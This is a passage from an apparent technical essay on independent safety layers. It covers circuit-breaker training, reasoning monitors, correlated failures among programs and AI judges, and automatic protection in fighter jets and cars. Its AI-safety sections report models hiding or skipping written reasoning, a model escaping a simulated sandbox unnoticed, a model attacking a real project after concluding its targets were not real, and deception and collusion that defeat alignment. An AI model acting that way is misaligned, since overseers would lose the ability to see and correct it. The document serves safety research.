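An earlier method put the interruption inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it chooses each token. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected examples of harmful answers and retrained the model so that those answers no longer produced their usual representations. If the retrained model starts to write something harmful, it should then produce nonsense or a refusal.

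The training minimizes two quantities. For harmful examples, it is the similarity between the old and new representations:

max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For harmless examples, the loss is the distance between the old and new representations, ‖r_old − r_new‖, so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The training set contains harmful answers but does not need examples of the attacks that might produce them.

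Zou and colleagues tested two small open models in ten settings, nine of which involved an attack. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama model. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. The Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. In a separate test with software tools, the same training cut harmful actions by more than 80%.

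They also tried a more conventional trip, a probe that monitored the representations and halted the answer when it detected harm. In the five settings of the comparison, the better of two probes reduced the Llama model's rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit-breaker training reduced it to 3.1%. The probe's test was easier because none of the attacks targeted it.

Circuit breakers are trained on types of harm rather than types of attack. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time, each model resisted requests in that category well, and its protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Circuit breakers therefore help mainly when the cause of a harm is unknown, rather than when the harm itself is unmeasured.

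Less than two months after the circuit breaker method appeared, Schwinn (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a stronger attack could defeat it every time. Even without that result, a circuit breaker would not count as an independent protection layer, because it is part of the model it protects. A company that retrains the model for another purpose may damage the circuit breaker without noticing.

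### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The usual cause-specific monitor for vision models detects unfamiliar data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gave reasons to doubt that such detectors are enough, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they are.

In one example, Guérin and colleagues use a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The model classified 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly, and still got 80.4% right when they doubled the pictures' brightness.

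Suppose a company gives the model 100 original pictures and 100 brightened ones, and has a perfect detector that rejects every brightened picture and accepts every original. The measured accuracies give these results:

| Brightness factor | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 6 |
| 4 | 38 | 62 | 6 |

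At a factor of two, four out of five rejections are false trips. The six wrong answers on ordinary pictures always get through, and improving the detector wouldn't stop them, because it already separates strange pictures from ordinary ones perfectly. The detector is most useful on pictures so strange that the model usually fails.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors in 54 scenarios that included new kinds of object, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that a monitor could be very good at detecting unfamiliar images and still give a false impression of safety. Ranking the monitors by that skill also failed to identify the one that caught errors best. They recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they reject.

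This is advice on how to score a monitor, not a new kind of sensor. When the model is in use, nobody knows the right answer, so the monitor still has to infer an error from the model's confidence or internal activity. But the advice does affect how engineers build monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the model gets even some of its training pictures wrong, and Guérin and colleagues built better monitors by leaving those pictures out.

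Later work has applied the idea to aircraft that use cameras to land. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction and treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that checks inside the model for the features it needs to judge the aircraft's position, and discards the answer if they are missing. The model can fail to pick up these features even when the image seems normal and the answer is confident.

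Not every wrong answer causes harm. An image classifier that mistakes a frog for a ship hurts nobody, and a landing system can tolerate a small position error at high altitude but not just above the runway. Detecting errors is closer to detecting harm than detecting unfamiliar images is, but engineers also need a rule for when an error is dangerous.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

The best argument for monitoring an agent's inputs and reasoning is that it can allow earlier intervention. If an agent that pays invoices writes in its chain of thought that it will follow instructions hidden in one, a monitor can stop it before it sends any money. Reasoning monitors are therefore most valuable when a single irreversible act causes the harm.

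Such monitors are already common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

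*Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) found that when models were not trying to hide anything, monitors that read only the models' reasoning caught about 96% to 98% of malicious behaviour, compared with 8% to 20% for monitors that read only their actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found much lower scores for action-only monitors. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that practical monitors of reasoning can outperform practical monitors of outputs.

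Some of these tests favour reasoning monitors by design. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a common kind, in which researchers change a model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and test whether a monitor can tell that the model's reasoning changed too. The monitor has to identify a cause of the behaviour, and the natural place to look for it is the model's reasoning.

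An action-only monitor also differs from a spending cap. The monitor is usually a language model that reads a list of actions and decides whether they look suspicious, which is hard when each action could be innocent, whereas the cap only adds up the money spent. The low scores for action-only monitors therefore don't show how well a direct measurement of harm would work.

Reasoning monitors can also miss harmful acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the condition they depend on: whenever a harmful act requires reasoning, that reasoning must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. This condition doesn't cover harmful acts that need no reasoning, or a model that plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one. If the paying agent misreads a decimal point, its reasoning may look sensible, so that only the size of the payment reveals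 the error.

A model's stated reasons can also be bad. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were not real. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted this justification would let the attack continue, whereas a block on unapproved contact with outside projects would work whatever the model believed.

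Results from a developer's own monitoring are more modest than the 96% to 98%. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. These counts imply that a single run caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of catching each attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten runs. Half of them did, so running the same monitor again is a poor substitute for adding a different one.

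### Reasoning that reveals less

A reasoning monitor works less well if a model can do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, or can control what it writes. Both abilities grew quickly during 2026.

OpenAI and several universities built a test with more than 13,000 tasks that measures whether models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as its style. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in the first results, 13 models had success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%. This was reassuring, because a model with little control over its reasoning can't easily keep things out of it.

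Later in the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions about 61% of the time on reasoning of moderate length, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power.

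Astra also triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but if the warnings depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that writes less would trigger fewer even if it behaved no better.

The UK AI Security Institute published its own measurements on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models the institute had tested was about six minutes.

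An independent estimate is similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, has a 50% success rate on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same group had forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

These measurements show what models can do when researchers ask them to. 凤凰网 notes that the institute has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in normal use, and that even recent models have difficulty controlling reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Reasoning on long tasks therefore still gives a monitor some useful information. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's ability to rely on such monitoring as "progressively diminishing", in a passage quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*. In 2025 he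 co-wrote a paper that asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. The institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring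 useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

That monitor had to decide whether a series of actions looked like an escape. A sensor on the sandbox's network connection could instead trip whenever the agent reached anything outside, without judging its actions or reasons. The sensor would respond only once the agent was already out, so it would have to cut the connection before the agent could do damage there.

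## Experiments on whether protection layers fail together

If a company monitors an agent's actions and also puts a sensor on its network connection, it can multiply the two layers' failure rates to get the probability that both fail, but only if the layers fail independently. As Littlewood and Rushby explained, even separately built layers may fail on the same hard demands, and only experiments can show how often they do. Software engineers ran such experiments on ordinary programs in the 1980s, and researchers have recently made similar measurements on language models.

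### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

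Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on 1,000,000 random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a well-tested reference program.

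Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. From the 27 failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two versions would fail on the same input if failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Over 1,000,000 inputs, this gives about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

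One version failed on only 71 inputs, but two versions from the other university also failed on all 71. A vote among these three would have been no more reliable than the first version alone.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the requirements.

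### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment used a casual programming process, a small problem and too few acceptance tests. They also said their own study had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together, because two programs with different mistakes in unrelated places can still fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for such shared failures. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

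Their best evidence came from another experiment, by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 versions, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. According to the abstract of that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, hardware parts that wear out can fail independently, so spare parts help a great deal, but the same does not automatically follow for design mistakes in software.

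The critics were right that one small student project could not settle the question for all software, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. Knight and Leveson also had not claimed that voting was useless. In their data, groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single versions. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. Multiplying failure rates as if they were independent would therefore have understated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

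### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 69 programs from the same specification, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. On 1,000,000 inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

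Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent them from failing together. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting easily removes mistakes that only one program makes. Voting helped much less with mistakes that programs shared. At the 95th percentile, groups of three failed 419 times, compared with 429 for single programs.

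### Wrong answers that language models share

A company might expect two language models from different developers to fail more independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

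Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 14 points higher on the first and 5 on the second. Choosing the two best models from different companies may therefore be a poor way to get independent errors.

The questions might explain some of this. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, and many of those may come from misleading options or errors in the answer key. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and compared only models from different developers. Across 130 models, more capable models still made more similar mistakes, and harder questions increased the similarity only slightly. Even so, *Shared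 Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that similar training text, question design and a faulty answer key would all produce correlated errors.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ, Littlewood and Rushby's covariance formula becomes

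P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs, both are wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The second judge therefore catches only about 40% of the first one's errors. The estimate is rough because each judge made only about 30 errors.

Small open-weight models were much weaker judges, wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. By the same kind of calculation, a frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs. If either judge could halt an agent, and missed dangers behaved like these errors, adding a small model as a second layer would let fewer dangers through than adding another frontier model, but it would also cause many more false trips.

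### When one model judges another

A model that reviews another model's work tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge and scored other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's developer, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges graded free-text answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

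A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli summarized the overlap with a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

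effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

Any one protection layer can stop the harm, so the number of times the whole panel failed is more relevant to such layers. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one question in 25,000. They were all wrong on 51 of 1,000, or about one in 20. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these 51 were debatable, but difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

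A panel's majority vote can also be wrong when some of its models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Letting any model raise an alarm would have used more of the models' knowledge but also caused many false alarms.

Comparing the answers of a panel's members cannot reveal an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a general version of this. Because of this limit, a company needs some cases whose correct answers it knows from another source.

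### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

The same question arises about methods that try to make a model safe in the first place. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Cost: the technique makes systems weaker or dearer, so developers do not use it.
- Jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
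- Deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- Spread: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

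| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Evaluation | Generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Training on AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weaker supervisor trains stronger model | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
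| Changing a model's internal representations | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| "Scientist AI", which explains but does not act | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Human splits tasks among AIs, then trains on the results | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. The three cheapest training methods share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together adds little protection against these conditions. Debate and changes to internal representations complement each other much better, because generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

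Dung and Mai reached these entries by reasoning from the literature, and they call the work exploratory. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column may not fail on the same occasions. Some entries are also debatable. They warn in the text that deception and collusion could affect the last technique, but mark neither as a problem in the table. The comparison is useful for choosing which combinations to test, but they measured no failure rates, so it can't be used to calculate how often techniques would fail together. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls that act from outside the model, including outcome-triggered shutdown.

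### Making a layer more independent

According to Sakharov, protection channels are less likely to fail together when they use different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths, ways of acting or power supplies. For example, a change in flow, pressure or temperature at a particle detector can reveal a cooling failure, and a separate system can then cut the electrical power.

The company that runs the paying agent could do something similar by having its trip read the bank balance while its other monitors read the agent's log. A missing log entry would then not stop both layers from detecting a problem. But the balance changes only once money has moved, so the trip would act later. Legitimate changes to the balance, such as the monthly payroll, could also cause false trips.

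Separate credentials and hardware keep an agent, or an attacker who controls the agent's server, from raising the trip's limit. But they give the company another machine to maintain and test, and when that machine fails, the agent has to stop too. Knight and Leveson point out that extra components can make a whole system less reliable.

Replacing a learned monitor with a simple rule removes a larger source of shared failures. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a robot's controller and a guardrail built on a similar model may share training data, design choices and tests. A rule that compares a total with a limit shares none of these. Training the model further does not provide this independence, and Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on such training to having a fox guard a henhouse.

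The main drawback of a simple rule is that it detects fewer kinds of harm. *Synergistic Simplex* acknowledges this for self-driving cars, where the safety layer's guarantee does not cover functions that the layer neither monitors nor controls, such as lane detection. Suppose that seven of the fleet's ten dangerous events a year would lose money and three would leak customer records. A spending limit that stops 99% of the first kind and none of the second would let about 3.1 harms through, while a learned monitor that stops 80% of each kind would let 2 through.

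With both layers in place, at most 0.67 harms a year get through: 0.6 leaks that the learned monitor misses and at most 0.07 losses of money. This figure does not assume that the layers fail independently, because it is calculated from only the better layer for each kind of harm.

Giving one safeguard a different owner protects against managers who relax every safeguard at once. For example, the company's bank could set the spending limit and refuse to raise it without a review. Bloomfield and Rushby note that standards for critical systems require more technical and organizational independence as the stakes rise. But an outside owner knows less about the system, may need confidential data and will probably take longer to approve legitimate changes.

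A protection layer owned by an outsider adds little independence if it uses a similar model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.42 when the judges came from different providers and 0.40 when they came from the same one. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model of a different type.

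If the company has to use a second model, it can at least choose one that is measurably different from the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. Beyond the number expected by chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak, so this method can help narrow the choice but cannot replace testing the chosen pair.

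### When multiplication is justified

Some designers of AI safeguards multiply the failure rates of separate layers. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates the chance that an attack gets past each of four layers around a government chatbot, then multiplies the estimates to get a 0.045% chance of an attack getting past all four in the ideal case. It also warns that three of the four layers interpret the meaning of text and may fail on the same attack. The experiments on language models suggest that this warning deserves more weight than the 0.045% estimate.

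The evidence is clearly against multiplying the failure probabilities of two learned models without first testing whether they fail independently. The case for multiplying is better when one layer is a learned monitor and the other is a simple trip with its own sensor, because these probably share fewer failures. But nobody can yet say how many fewer, since none of these experiments tested such a pair. They compared programs with programs and models with models, mostly on exam questions or the quality of answers.

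A company can directly measure how often its layers fail together if it only needs to support a modest claim. Multiplying the separate failure rates of the fleet's monitors and trip gives a joint failure rate of 8.6%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the company would need about 34 dangerous events in a row without a joint failure, which would take more than three years at ten events a year. Staged events would be quicker but would mostly cover known failure modes.

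The company cannot feasibly confirm very low joint failure rates by experiment. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands, and the company would need about three million demands without a joint failure to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to accept without experiments.

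Even without a measurement, the company knows that two layers never fail together more often than the better one fails alone. The fleet's trip alone lets 2 harms a year through, so the monitors and the trip together let through at most 2. The company should plan for 2 harms a year, rather than the 0.86 that multiplication gives, until it has tested the trip on events that the monitors missed.

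## Automatic protection in service: aircraft, cars, exchanges and an accelerator

Staged tests mostly cover failure modes engineers already know. Protection layers in regular service also face unplanned demands, and several have public records going back ten years or more. The four below respond to a dangerous state or an early harm, whatever its cause.

| System | Trigger | Response | Main weakness in service |
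| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter aircraft | The predicted flight path meets the ground | Roll level, pull up, return control to the pilot | Depends on the aircraft's own power and navigation data |
| Car | A collision is seconds away | Brake | Poor detection in the dark; braking for nothing |
| Particle accelerator | Too many particles escape from the beam | Steer the beam into an absorber | Covers only the hazards of the beam |
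| Exchange | Prices move too far or too fast | Pause trading | Traders anticipate the pause |

### Recovering a fighter aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014, takes control for a few seconds to prevent these crashes.

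Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides from 2009, describes how it decides when to act:

1. It scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest point at each distance.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and a climb.
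3. It compares the path with the profile, allows for errors in both, and starts the recovery at the last moment when the path still clears the ground.

In this form of runtime assurance, a monitor keeps simulating the backup manoeuvre. Its calculation does not take the pilot's condition into account.

In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, Shapiro recounts a 2016 rescue. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor kept calling "recover" over the radio. The student was less than four seconds from impact when the system rolled the aircraft upright and climbed. At first the instructor did not know whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. They found out after the mission from the recording of the cockpit display.

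The same trigger worked in June 2020, when the danger had a different cause. An F-22 pilot flying in cloud over Alaska was looking at a display and rolled the aircraft partly upside down without noticing. The aircraft dived at about 600 miles per hour, and the system levelled it about 2,600 feet above the ground, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of its Israeli branch gave these figures on 2 December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The aircraft count may be out of date, because an earlier EurAsian Times article also gave it as 12.

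Even a single save can be hard to classify. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three F-22 rescues, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up without further help.

A count of saves also omits the crashes the system failed to prevent. The programme had faced a similar problem before. Shapiro writes that the Air Force halted it in the 1990s because of data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, found that the study behind the decision had not accounted for flying hours. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being unable to react, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

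In 2016 the Air Force expected, from past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. By the current count, it has already saved more than 10 lives but not yet more than 14 aircraft. This rough comparison suggests that the system is preventing at least as many deaths as the Air Force expected.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. That would be a probability of failure on demand of 0.02, within the band for safety integrity level 1. But the figure is based on past accidents, and engineers used it as a design target. In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If real demands were like the tests, the Air Force could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 recovery in 500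 would fail. However, the test crews chose their dives in advance and flew aircraft in working order.

### The rule against nuisance activations

Pilots can switch the system off, so its protection depends on whether they tolerate it. The designers had a rule against interfering with the pilot, and they had to express that rule as a number to apply it.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers worked out when the system should take over. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers used this to find the earliest moment at which pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The latest possible moment is when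 a recovery at the aircraft's full performance would just clear the ground. The system has to act between these two moments, an interval called the "nuisance budget".

The engineers measured this interval in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground. An aircraft at 600 miles per hour covers about 1,300 feet in a second and a half, and one at 300 miles per hour covers half that. A system that triggered at a fixed height would therefore act too early for slow aircraft or too late for fast ones.

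The same measure made the tests safer. Skoog planned to simulate every run first and begin with dives that would leave the crew at least four seconds to react if the system did nothing. For the dives that imitated real accidents, the crew would reduce the margin to three seconds, then two, then one and a half, and stop whenever they became uncomfortable. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reports that engineers later adjusted the predicted paths and height margins to cover more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

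Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. Interviews with so few people, all of them test pilots, can't show how often ordinary squadrons switch the system off or how often it activates needlessly. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move closer together as an automatic recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to judge how low they can go.

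### One electrical fault, two lost safeguards

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off into cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a partial loss of electrical power 11 seconds later. The main instruments began showing a false horizon without any failure warning. When the power was disrupted, the aircraft also reported a failure in Auto GCAS, which disabled the recovery that a pilot can start manually. The pilot became disoriented, descended much too low and ejected less than three minutes after take-off, with minor injuries. The $29 million aircraft was destroyed.

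This looks like a common-cause failure. One fault left the pilot disoriented near the ground and disabled the layer meant to protect against that. Skoog lists Auto GCAS's lack of additional sensors as an advantage. This makes the system cheaper to install but, unlike the ejection seat, dependent on the aircraft's own navigation data. The power loss had made those data invalid, so Auto GCAS might not have saved the aircraft even if it had kept running.

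A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when it loses power. Auto GCAS cannot do the same, because an aircraft in flight has no safe state to default to when power fails. Its rule to do no harm lets it act only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, so with bad data it must do nothing. The investigators could not find the source of the electrical fault, and thought it could have been any piece of electrical equipment or wiring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024).

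### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to estimate how soon the car will hit something. It usually warns the driver first, and brakes if the driver does too little. The system works the same way whether the driver is asleep, drunk or reading a message.

Far more cars than fighters have such a system, so the estimates of its effect are much better. In 2025, PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US road safety agency NHTSA, published a comparison of cars with and without it. The system reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%.

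A 52% reduction means that about half of the crashes still happen, so automatic braking falls far short of even the lowest safety integrity level. It is still one of the more useful safety devices in a car, because rear-end crashes are so common. The 52% also leaves out crashes that the brakes made less severe.

Sensors explain part of the gap. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that systems able to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. The systems' response was no different in the dark, but their sensors failed to trigger it.

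False braking is harder to measure because most of it leaves no crash report. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 drivers complained that their cars braked with nothing in the way. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars, but many drivers never complain, and the complaint count does not measure how often a given car brakes for nothing. False braking can also cause the harm the system is meant to prevent, since the car behind may hit the one that brakes.

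In October 2021, a Tesla software update caused some cars to brake unexpectedly when two chips stopped communicating properly. Tesla responded to these false trips by switching off emergency braking in affected cars, which left drivers without that protection layer while the company prepared a fix. It then formally recalled nearly 12,000 of the cars.

NHTSA's 2024 rule for new cars includes tests for both kinds of error in automatic braking. A car has to stop for vehicles and pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark, but it must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. These are only two of the many harmless situations a car meets in a year.

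### Dust in the Large Hadron Collider

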